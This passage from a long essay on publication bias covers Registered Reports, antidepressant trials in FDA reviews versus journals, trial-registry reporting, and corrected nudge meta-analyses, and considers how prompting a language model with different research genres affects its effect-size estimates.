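Preregistration alone is a weaker safeguard. It can discourage p-hacking and HARKing, but often nobody checks the article against the plan, and no journal has promised to publish the result, so an editor can still reject a null result.

Even so, one widely cited comparison found much smaller effects in preregistered work. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) sampled papers from 90 psychology journals and took the first effect relevant to each paper's main question. They expressed effects as correlation coefficients (r), which, ignoring sign, run from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The median was 0.36 across 684 effects without preregistration and 0.16 across 89 with it. For two groups of equal size, these medians correspond to a d of about 0.77 and 0.32.

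Some of the preregistered papers were Registered Reports, but these don't explain why effects were small in the preregistered papers as a whole. The average effect was 0.18 in Registered Reports and 0.22 in the other preregistered papers. Subject matter could explain the small effects, since preregistration is more common in some parts of psychology than in others and Schäfer and Schwarz did not match the preregistered papers with the non-preregistered ones.

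A later comparison left Registered Reports out and matched the rest more closely. It covered 193 preregistered psychology studies and 193 unregistered ones from the same years with overlapping reference lists. The results were much less favourable to preregistration:

| Measure | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Mean effect (r) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
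| Median effect (r) | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |

The differences in sample size and power analysis were clear. The difference in effect size was not statistically significant, although the data don't rule out a modest reduction. Median effect sizes were smaller for Registered Reports in both comparisons, but the gap was 0.20 in one and 0.02 in the other.

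The later comparison also has a weakness. For preregistered studies, the coders looked up the result of each planned hypothesis, but for the others they counted nearly every test in the results section, including many that the authors may have cared little about. Authors have less reason to push minor tests towards significance, so counting these tests may have lowered the rate of positive results in unregistered studies and hidden a real difference.

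Larger samples improve published estimates even when selection for significant results is unchanged. A simple correlation must reach about 0.18 to be significant with 116 participants, but only about 0.13 with 216, so small effects can be published with less exaggeration. Prompting a model to write a preregistered study may therefore help somewhat because such studies have larger samples, but the evidence that they leave fewer null results unreported is weak.

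### Departures from the plan

A plan protects against bias only if researchers follow it or admit where they didn't. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a check by a team led by Peter Clayson, who has studied recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Of 385 preregistered studies and Registered Reports, 92 had led to published papers. The team compared each paper with its plan on eight points, such as sample size, rules for excluding data and statistical method. Only 15 papers (16%) followed the plan in full. On average, papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered.

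Those figures combine preregistrations with Registered Reports, where departures should be rarer. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), a guide for neuropsychologists, researchers can make only minor changes after a Registered Report is accepted, and need the editor's approval. Researchers may also change a plan for good reasons and explain why, so a mismatch is not necessarily concealed. The harm comes from undisclosed changes, which lead readers to mistake an analysis chosen after seeing the data for one chosen before.

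Readers can detect such changes only if they can see the plan. In 2018, half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted Registered Reports required authors to make the accepted plan public. In a later count, 87% of 213 journals did. Readers of older Registered Reports therefore often have to trust that reviewers checked for changes.

Vague plans are also a problem, because an author with a loosely worded prediction can find support for it in several different results without departing from the plan. O'Mahony expected Registered Reports to state their hypotheses more clearly than ordinary articles, but found no difference. About 69% of the hypotheses in an average Registered Report were clearly identifiable, against 68% in an ordinary article. She also cites 2022 work by Scheel, which found many hypotheses in Registered Reports too unclear for readers to tell how the authors had tested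 them.

### Using the genre in a prompt

Registered Reports are useful as prompts because researchers write the opening sections before anyone knows the results, an advantage that has little to do with how often those results are null. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that the Stage 1 manuscript later becomes the introduction and methods of the finished article. A model given this text therefore has to predict the results without hints from the opening. The introduction to an ordinary article is a worse prompt because researchers usually write or revise it after seeing the results.

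The term "Registered Report" is a less dependable cue. O'Mahony found genuine Registered Reports that never use it and other articles that use it wrongly. She removed 40 articles in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* from her database after discovering that the journal gave an "International Registered Report" number to any article with a protocol published in a journal, including some that had never had in-principle acceptance.

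Citations may restore some of the bias. O'Mahony found that, within each format, articles with more supported hypotheses tended to collect more citations. Each citation usually adds a sentence about the finding to another paper, and a model may train on all of these sentences. Registered Reports with supported hypotheses could therefore influence the model's answers more than those without, even though both were published.

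The larger danger is an estimate that is too low. The comparisons by Scheel and colleagues and by O'Mahony counted confirmed hypotheses, not effect sizes, and "not supported" doesn't mean that the effect is zero. Suppose a Registered Report has two groups of 85 people, which gives about 90% power if the true effect is d = 0.5. If the true effect is 0.2, about 74% of such studies will fail to reach significance. All the studies, significant or not, would still give useful estimates, and those estimates would average 0.2.

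A model that has learned mainly that registered reports find null results might underestimate effects. If it writes "no effect" in 74% of its continuations and a typical significant estimate, about 0.39, in the rest, its average is 0.10, counting "no effect" as zero, which is half the true effect. A user should therefore ask for the estimate and its confidence interval instead of whether the hypothesis was supported, and include non-significant estimates in the average.

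## Antidepressant trials in journals, regulators' files and registries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its own record of many antidepressant trials that also appear in journals. Both records describe the same drugs and patients, so any difference between them has to come from reporting. Comparisons between Registered Reports and ordinary articles, by contrast, can't fully separate publication bias from differences in the questions researchers study.

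A company that wants to sell a drug in the US must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. The protocol sets in advance the primary outcome, which decides whether the trial succeeded, and how it will be analyzed. The company later submits the results of that analysis with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own checks. FDA reviews therefore cover failed trials as well as successful ones, so the filter w_g in the formula for genre is nearly flat.

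### Trials missing from the journals

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, collected FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 placebo-controlled trials and 12,564 patients. They searched databases and reference lists for an article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none. To match an article to a trial, they compared the drug, doses, sample size, duration, any comparison drug and the lead investigator. Few articles named a primary outcome, so the team used the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results.

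| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared to have positive results. The FDA judged 51% of the trials it reviewed to be positive.

The articles on the 11 recast trials engaged in outcome switching, which means presenting a different main outcome from the one in the protocol. Nine of them omitted the non-significant primary result, and two placed it below a more favourable one. Positive trials were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to be published in a journal, far below the ratio of over 30 that Andrews and Kasy estimated for experimental economics and psychology. But positive trials were about 12 times as likely as the others to appear in an article that agreed with the FDA.

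The average effect (Hedges's g, which is d with a small correction for sample size) was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA reviews, an inflation of 32%. In the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, which explains about 60% of the gap, and favourable reporting of the published trials added the remaining 0.04. A genre in which every trial was published but authors could choose which outcome to stress would therefore keep a good part of the bias.

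Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles covering several trials, so they probably counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared only in such articles. In the corrected figures, each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when its trials were combined.

### Differences between drugs

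The inflation varied widely from drug to drug. The last column of this table shows the result of dividing every journal figure by 1.32 to remove the average inflation.

| Drug | FDA | Journals | Inflation | Journals ÷ 1.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nefazodone | 0.26 | 0.44 | 69% | 0.33 |
| Sertraline | 0.26 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.32 |
| Mirtazapine | 0.35 | 0.57 | 61% | 0.43 |
| Escitalopram | 0.31 | 0.36 | 16% | 0.27 |
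| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.29 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Paroxetine, controlled-release | 0.32 | 0.36 | 11% | 0.27 |

Sertraline looks more effective than escitalopram in the journals but less effective in the FDA reviews, although differences this small could be due to chance.

Even so, a uniform discount works rather well. Dividing every journal figure by 1.32 reduces the average difference from the FDA figures, across all 12 drugs, from 0.11 to 0.04. This overstates the discount's accuracy, because the 1.32 comes from the same FDA files. But the genre prompt is worth using only if it improves on a uniform discount, which means lowering the estimate for nefazodone by more than the estimate for controlled-release paroxetine.

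Readers can't tell from the journal articles which drugs need the larger correction. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a reanalysis of the same data, reports that results were unpublished for 67% of bupropion trials, 60% of sertraline trials, and none of the fluoxetine or controlled-release paroxetine trials. It also plots each published trial's effect against its precision. These funnel plots often look lopsided when small negative trials are missing, but they showed no sign of this for any of the 12 drugs. A model trained only on the journal articles would have had little basis for treating sertraline differently from fluoxetine.

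### Newer antidepressants

The gap has since shrunk. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47%) appeared as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs.

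Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in a joint article that combined their data and reported a significant benefit. Its main analysis handled dropouts differently from the primary analysis in the FDA's reviews. Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's results for the two trials and calculated an effect of 0.10, which was not significant.

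The four drugs' combined average effect was 0.24 in the FDA reviews and 0.29 in the journals, so inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The comparison has no formal significance test, and the gap disappears if the analysis includes only doses the FDA clearly approved. But that restriction favours doses that did well in trials, which companies report more openly.

The whole gap comes from desvenlafaxine, whose estimate rises from 0.24 in the regulators' files to 0.31 in the journals, and vilazodone, whose estimate rises from 0.16 to 0.28. The two records almost agree on levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. Vilazodone's inflation of 75% is larger than that of any older drug. Estimates from a model prompted to write a journal article would therefore need a large correction for vilazodone but almost none for vortioxetine.

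Turner and colleagues think that new rules on registering trials and posting results played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway. That publicity makes antidepressants as a class a poor test of the remedy, because a model may have learned the corrected figures from articles about the scandal and would then give them under any heading. A less famous case, such as vilazodone, would be a better test.

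### What a registry entry contains

Public registries include many trials that are never part of an application to the FDA. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry and the largest in the world, opened in 2000. Before a trial has results, its entry is a form that lists the sponsor (the organisation or person responsible for the trial), the condition, the phase and design, the treatment in each group, the locations, the primary and secondary outcomes, and the expected completion date.

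After the trial, the sponsor can add results as tables. Gottfried (2026), in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, lists what they cover:

- how many participants entered and left each group;
- their age, sex and other characteristics at the start;
- primary and secondary outcomes, with any appropriate statistical tests;
- adverse events, meaning medical problems that occur during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused them.

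Registry staff review the tables before posting them. The format has no discussion or conclusion, which leaves little room for the kind of spin that Yun and colleagues tested.

Registries would have revealed little about the antidepressant trials missing from journals. The FDA had approved 10 of the 12 older drugs before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. For the newer drugs, Turner and colleagues list registry numbers where they exist, and none of the six unpublished trials has one. A model prompted to write a registry entry on vilazodone would have had no entries for the five trials that would lower its estimate of the drug's effect.

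### Missing results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007, a US law, requires sponsors of certain trials to post results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. A rule in force since January 2017 clarified which trials the law covers, and sponsors who don't comply risk fines of more than $10,000 a day. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most studies in the registry fall outside these requirements, including observational studies, phase 1 drug trials and studies of behavioural treatments. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, from the Bennett Institute at Oxford, gives talking treatments for mental health problems as an example of what is probably exempt. Anyone using registry prompts to compare antidepressants with psychotherapy would therefore find a legal duty to post results only among the antidepressant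 trials.

Many sponsors fail to meet the legal duty to report results on time, or at all, where it applies. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. Trials with US government sponsors had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%. The odds of submitting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. The odds of submitting at all were 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest.

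More recent figures are only a little better. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials that very likely fall under the law had no results in the registry, and that it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about them. At that point it had never collected a fine, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. In October it sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

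For some sponsors, more trials have journal articles than have results in a registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had published articles on 69% of them but posted results in the registry for 46%.

The bias these gaps cause in an estimate depends on which results are missing. If sponsors fail to post because they are small or disorganised, the posted trials could still give a fair average. The FDA's commissioner blames companies that suppress unfavourable results, and some cases fit this explanation. TechTarget reports that Ocugen posted a trial of an eye drug only after a warning in 2022, and the trial had missed its primary outcomes. But none of these compliance figures shows whether the results of posted and unposted trials differ.

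Of the older antidepressants' trials, 31% never reached a journal, which is close to the share now missing from the registry. If a registry lacked those same trials but reported the rest accurately, its average would be 0.37. If it instead lacked a random 31% of the trials, its average would be about 0.31. Both averages would be closer to the truth than the journals' 0.41.

### Adverse events

Registries may help most with estimates of harm. Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, randomly sampled drug trials with posted results and found that half had no journal article. For 202 trials with both posted results and an article, they checked whether each source gave the numbers needed for a meta-analysis.

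| Complete information on | ClinicalTrials.gov | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Primary outcome | 79% | 69% |
| Flow of participants | 64% | 48% |

Serious adverse events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects. The registry's advantage is largest for harms, probably because its form has fields for them and staff check the entries, while researchers are freer to leave them out of an article. Of the articles without full details, 15% listed only adverse events that differed significantly between groups. Most trials are too small to detect a difference in a rare harm, so this practice leaves out many real harms.

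Hartung, Zarin and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database and peer-reviewed publications*, compared registry results with journal articles for a random sample of late-stage trials. Among 84 trials with serious adverse events in the registry, 11 articles did not mention such events, five reported none, and 21 gave a different number, so the sources disagreed for 44% of these trials. Hartung and colleagues could not say which source was more accurate, although the registry's account of harms may be more comprehensive.

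Later studies of particular fields also find gaps in the articles. In *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, all 99 registry entries reported adverse events, but only 21 of the 45 matching articles did so completely. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The number of adverse events differed between registry and article in 62% of its comparisons, and five serious events appeared only in the registry.

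Sponsors are less likely to post results from safety trials than from efficacy trials. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in 2026 on a small sample of 76 completed trials that the FDA had requested or required after approving a drug. Results were on ClinicalTrials.gov for 89% of the efficacy trials but only 65% of the safety trials, which are run to find harms.

The tables also omit information needed to judge risk. Sponsors don't have to list non-serious events that affect 5% of a group or less, and almost all the entries that Riveros and colleagues examined listed only the more common ones. A model that has learned from these tables may therefore leave out a side effect that affects 2% of patients, and a user could mistake the omission for a risk of zero. Severity is often missing too. According to *The quality of reporting general safety parameters and immune-related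 adverse events*, which covers trials of a class of cancer drugs, every article used a standard scale for severity, but only 12% of the registry entries graded it in a similar way. For harms, then, a user would do better to sample both genres than to replace articles with registry entries.

### Changed outcomes and late registration

A registry entry can name the primary outcome before the trial begins, so readers can use it to catch outcome switching. *Major discrepancies between what clinical trial registries record* compared 20 published trials in children with their entries. In 11 of them, the authors had changed or demoted a primary outcome or promoted a secondary one.

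Detecting discrepancies between trial registrations and publications has done little to stop them. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* reviewed 89 articles on the problem and found only one in which researchers had tried to correct the discrepancies. Those researchers wrote to editors about 58 trials from five journals over six weeks. In a separate experiment, giving peer reviewers information about a study's registration had no detectable effect on discrepancies.

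Mismatches between journal and registry results may have become less common. *Study Finds Widespread Problems in Reporting of Clinical Trial Results* (Gaffney, 2014) describes a comparison in which 93 of 96 trials in leading journals had at least one discrepancy with the registry. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) reports discrepancies in 74% of a set of phase III trials published in 2016 and 2017, but neither figure shows whether the journal or the registry was right.

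A registry entry is a safeguard only if the sponsor files it before the trial starts. Sponsors did this for 64% of the California trials. In the rest, researchers could have chosen the registered outcome after seeing some of the data. A prompt for a registry entry should therefore include both the registration date and the start date, with the registration date earlier. Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding this kind of metadata, and it takes only one line.

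### From tables to an estimate

Readers of a registry entry usually have to calculate the effect size themselves. Riveros and colleagues found that, for trials with a continuous outcome such as a depression score, every entry gave an average for each group and 96% gave a measure of spread, compared with 90% and 64% of articles. But only 39% of entries gave the difference between groups with its confidence interval. In *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, 69% of the registry entries lacked the p-value, the statistical method or both. Entries also contain too little detail about methods for a reader to judge a trial's risk of bias.

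Using the genre in a prompt therefore takes an extra step. Many entries have no results, so the prompt has to include the opening of the results tables, or the model may produce an entry that stops at the protocol. (Models that forecast from registry entries, discussed later, get only the protocol and a question about the outcome.) Suppose the model then writes that patients improved by 11 points on a depression scale with the drug and 8.5 with placebo, each with a standard deviation of 8. The effect is

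(11 - 8.5) / 8 = 0.31

which matches the FDA's average for the older antidepressants. But if either group's average is wrong by a single point, the effect changes by 0.125, which is more than the whole gap between the journals and the FDA. Averaging many continuations would reduce random errors of this kind, though not a consistent tendency to write too small an improvement for placebo.

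## Nudges in meta-analyses and in government trials

For antidepressants, the FDA's files contain the results that journals left out. Most questions have no such record, so anyone correcting for publication bias has to infer the missing results from the published ones. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Research on nudges shows how well this inference can work, because researchers have pooled the published experiments, corrected the pooled estimate in several ways, and separately collected every trial that two government teams ran.

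### The pooled estimate

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 455 effects from 214 publications, with about 2.1 million participants, and found an average d of 0.45. They later changed 50 of the effect sizes, removing a few that came from a retracted study (erikgahner.dk, *How effective is nudging? #3*). The corrected average is 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.48), from 447 effects.

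They used a random-effects model, the usual kind in psychology. It assumes that each study has its own true effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation τ (tau). Each estimate then gets a weight of

1 / (SE² + τ²)

where SE is its standard error. In the first version of the article, τ was about 0.48, larger than the average effect itself. With that much variation between studies, the weights become nearly equal. A study with 800 people in each group gets only about a third more weight than one with 25, although its estimate is more than five times as precise. Small studies are the ones that publication bias inflates most, and here they count almost in full.

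Mertens and colleagues looked for publication bias and found it. They calculated that the average effect would fall to 0.31 if the bias were moderate and to 0.03 if it were severe (0.08 with the corrected data). They thought the data only partly supported severe bias, and in the abstract they reported the average not adjusted for bias.

### Funnel plots and PET-PEESE

In a funnel plot, each study is a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. Missing small studies leave one bottom corner empty. The trim-and-fill method sets aside the most extreme small studies until the rest look symmetrical, re-estimates the centre, then puts them back and adds a mirror image of each on the other side.

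The precision-effect test (PET) fits a line through the dots instead:

d_i = b0 + b1 × SE_i + error

Each study is weighted by 1/SE², so more precise studies count for more. The intercept b0 is the line's predicted effect for a study so large that its standard error is zero, where selection for significance could no longer inflate a real effect. Egger's test is the test of whether the slope b1 differs from zero.

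If no nudge worked and journals published only significant positive results, the average published estimate would be 2.34 times its standard error, so the slope would be 2.34. The corrected nudge data give a slope of 2.10, close to this worst case. But a slope can also arise without selective publication, because researchers who expect a small effect recruit more people, and a small study can deliver a more intensive intervention.

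PET works well when the true effect is zero. When the effect is real, nearly all the large studies reach significance anyway, so the bias is tiny at first and grows faster as studies shrink. A straight line fits this curve badly, and its intercept tends to be too low. The precision-effect estimate with standard errors (PEESE) therefore uses the squared standard error:

d_i = b0 + b1 × SE_i² + error

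PET-PEESE combines them. If PET's intercept is significantly above zero, the analyst reports PEESE's intercept, and otherwise PET's.

The following six studies are invented.

| Study | Standard error | Estimate (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Their plain average is 0.35, and weighting by 1/SE² lowers it to 0.18. PET gives

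d = 0.02 + 1.87 × SE

and its intercept is not significant, so the corrected estimate is 0.02. PEESE would have given 0.11.

Now suppose study A had found 0.20 instead of 0.12, a difference well within ordinary sampling error. PET's intercept rises to 0.12 and becomes significant, so the analyst switches to PEESE and reports a modest effect of 0.18 instead of almost none.

### Selection models and model averaging

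A selection model estimates the filter itself. It gives each result a weight w that depends on its p-value, for instance 1 for significant results and some unknown smaller number for the rest. The probability of seeing a published estimate d_i is then

w(p_i) × f(d_i) / A_i

Here f is the normal distribution of estimates that the random-effects model predicts before any filtering, and A_i is the average weight over all the results that a study of this size could have produced. Fitting the model means finding the values of μ, τ and w that make the published results most probable. An estimated w of 0.1 for non-significant results would mean that researchers obtained about ten such results for each one published.

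This works without access to the missing studies. A smooth bell curve implies a certain number of results just short of significance, and if fewer appear, the model treats the gap as evidence that some were removed. The answer therefore depends on the bell curve being the right shape, and the dispute over nudges is largely about whether it is.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, avoided choosing between these methods. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) fits many models at once, some with selection weights and some with PET or PEESE, and includes models in which the average effect is exactly zero. Each model's share in the final answer follows from

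P(model | data) ∝ P(model) × P(data | model)

so models that predicted the data well count for more. The corrected estimate is the average of the models' estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

### The corrected estimates

Maier and colleagues estimated a corrected average effect of 0.04 for nudges, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections, including a selection model by Andrews and Kasy and an average of only the studies with adequate power.

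| Method | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 |
| Selection weights, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Selection weights, assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.08 |
| Adequately powered studies only | 0.07 |
| RoBMA | 0.04 |
| RoBMA, most precise result from each study | 0.11 |
| Andrews and Kasy's selection model | -0.01 |

Every method except the correction that assumes only moderate bias removes more than 70% of the average. But the methods share a dataset and some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

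The title of Maier and colleagues' letter is easy to misread, because the data barely favour either an average effect or none. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, was 0.95 for no average effect against some effect. Someone who started at even odds would end up 49% confident that the average is zero. The estimate of 0.04 averages models that assume no effect with models that don't, and if the average effect is not zero, it is probably nearer 0.08. When the analysis uses only the most precise result from each study, the probability of a zero average drops to 24%.

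The correction also differed between kinds of nudge, which a uniform discount would not reproduce. For nudges that provide information, such as nutrition labels, it lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.00, with strong evidence for no average effect. For nudges that restructure the choice, such as defaults, it lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive. But the separate estimates are fragile. The corrected average for food choices is 0.02 using all the results and 0.27 using the most precise ones.

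In *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich* (2022), Mertens and colleagues described the estimate of 0.43 as uncorrected for publication bias and largely consistent with other recent analyses. That consistency is weak support for the estimate if the other analyses draw on the same literature, with the same publication bias.

### What the average hides

*Meaningless Means #1* (2022), by the psychologists Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, examines the most extreme studies behind two of the averages in the nudge meta-analysis. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a study in a cafeteria, where people ate more pasta on days when the portions were 50% larger. Barbara Rolls, who co-wrote the study, objected that it involved no nudging.

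The effect size, d, was also inflated because customers who finished their pasta all had the same maximum score, which shrank the standard deviation. The effect on calories eaten over the whole meal was about 0.80, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

The largest effect of a reminder was 1.18, from text messages telling teenagers to go to bed. The messages had a significant effect among the 20 white participants but not in the full sample of 46, and the meta-analysis included only the subgroup result. The original researchers had reported the overall null result, so the meta-analysis itself introduced this selection bias.

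Simmons and colleagues conclude that both the raw and the corrected average are meaningless because they mix treatments with nothing in common. Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that policymakers can use an average to predict the effect of a nudge picked at random, and that it helps with noisy single results. Combining the bedtime study with their corrected estimates for similar nudges shrinks the study's estimated effect from 1.18 to 0.07, which is surely the better guess about the next such programme. Maier and colleagues also accepted that "No Overall Evidence" would have been a better title. Their corrected standard deviation of true effects is 0.32, and about a fifth of nudges have an effect above 0.3.

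Replication Index objects to the assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. A normal distribution centred on 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.32 puts about 45% of true effects below zero, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. RoBMA's explanation assumes that researchers suppressed a great many backfiring nudges. Replication Index suggests that most nudges may have small positive effects and a few have large ones, in which case there may be little to suppress. The published data alone aren't enough to choose between these explanations. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, also noticed the abrupt cut-off on the left of the distribution of published effects and thought publication bias was the likely cause.

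Replication Index uses a method that doesn't assume normality and estimates an average of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60) among positive results. This estimate can't replace the 0.04 because it leaves out the negative results, and someone planning a new nudge doesn't know in advance whether its result will be positive.

### When the corrections fail

Simulations can test a bias correction because the researcher sets the true effect. In *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) generated artificial literatures that varied in the true effect, how much it differed between studies, the number of studies, the amount of publication bias and the use of questionable research practices such as p-hacking. They compared the main correction methods on each literature and found that no method did best on all of them.

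R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, by one of the team, reports that an ordinary random-effects analysis outperformed all the corrections when there was no publication bias, even with some questionable practices. With publication bias, that analysis and trim-and-fill both found an effect close to 100% of the time when none existed. Trim-and-fill's estimate of 0.08 for nudges is therefore weak evidence of a small real effect.

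The other methods have weak points that follow from how they work:

- PET-PEESE needs studies of very different sizes. If all the studies are small, the line has to stretch a long way to reach a standard error of zero, and its intercept could land almost anywhere.
- A selection model needs some non-significant results in print. If there are none, it has little basis for estimating how many are missing.
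- P-curve, which uses only the significant results, overestimates the average when true effects vary, because studies of larger effects reach significance more often.

P-hacking causes a different kind of error because it produces many results that only just reach significance, as does heavy selection from a tiny effect. In simulations with Carter and colleagues' sample sizes, p-hacking made the corrected estimates too low by 0.1 to 0.2, according to Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025). If nudge researchers p-hacked a good deal, an error of that size could produce a corrected average near zero when the true average is small but positive.

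Carter and colleagues recommend running several methods and considering which conditions are plausible for the literature being studied. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) criticizes this approach for often producing inconsistent answers and no clear conclusion. For ego depletion, the subject of the next section, correction does lower an estimate of 0.6 to below 0.1.

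### Trials by government nudge units

A complete record avoids this guesswork. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analyses all the trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, the federal government's Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team. These 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people. The paper compares them with nudge experiments in academic journals, taken from two earlier meta-analyses.

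| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in take-up (percentage points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Rise relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

Take-up means the share of people who do what the nudge encourages. The nudge units' average effect is small but clearly above zero, which counts against reading the corrected meta-analyses as proof that nudges do nothing.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low power. Differences between the nudges, such as their topic and how they are meant to influence people, explain most of the rest.

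Publication bias accounts for 70% of the 7.3-point gap, or about 5.1 points. Removing it completely from the academic studies would leave an average of 3.6 points, still about two and a half times the nudge units' 1.4. In the formula for genre, this correction flattens w_g but leaves p(θ | q, g) unchanged, and that term still differs between genres because academics and civil servants try different nudges. An official who can change only the wording of a letter should expect 1.4 points rather than 3.6.

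Take-up figures and d are on different scales, but a rough conversion through log odds puts the nudge units' effect at about d = 0.05, close to RoBMA's 0.04. Part of the agreement is probably luck, because Mertens and colleagues say that only 7% of the studies in DellaVigna and Linos's analysis would have met their criteria. The same conversion puts the 3.6 points at about d = 0.10, so a near-zero figure for academic nudges could be an overcorrection.

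The units' record has small gaps. One result was reported only as not significant, and DellaVigna and Linos entered it as zero. Having a complete list of trials also doesn't guarantee that every result within each trial was reported. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* points out that DellaVigna and Linos assumed no selective reporting in the units' trials because they had the full set.

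DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the units' results. Most forecasters guessed too high, but those who worked on nudges in practice, and had seen trials fail, were almost perfectly calibrated. Journal articles mostly report the trials that succeeded, so a language model trained on them may forecast too high by default, as most people did.

### Meta-analyses against large replications

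Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) ran a similar check on other questions in psychology. They compared 15 meta-analyses with large, preregistered, multi-laboratory replications on the same topics. Such replications estimate effects precisely and are published whatever the result. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 pairs, and the meta-analyses' effects were on average almost three times as large as the replications'. Correcting the meta-analyses for bias, by three different methods, did not substantially improve the match.

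A replication project usually tests one procedure, often a simple one that dozens of laboratories can run, while a meta-analysis pools many procedures. If the chosen procedure is a weak version of the effect, their results should differ even without bias. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* and argue that the discrepancy remains unexplained. It would therefore be premature to attribute all of it to publication bias. The same is true for nudges, where almost a third of the gap has other causes.

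These ratios also show that no single discount fits all published effects. Dividing by 1.32 worked fairly well for the older antidepressants. Effects in the psychology meta-analyses would have to be divided by nearly 3, and those in the academic nudge trials by about 6 to match the government trials.

### Asking for a corrected meta-analysis

A language model asked to write a meta-analysis of nudges will probably put an average effect of 0.43 or 0.45 in the abstract, because the meta-analyses it imitates do so, even when they report a much lower figure further down. Asking for a bias-corrected meta-analysis instead points the model to the letters by Maier and colleagues and by Szaszi and colleagues, where the averages are close to zero.

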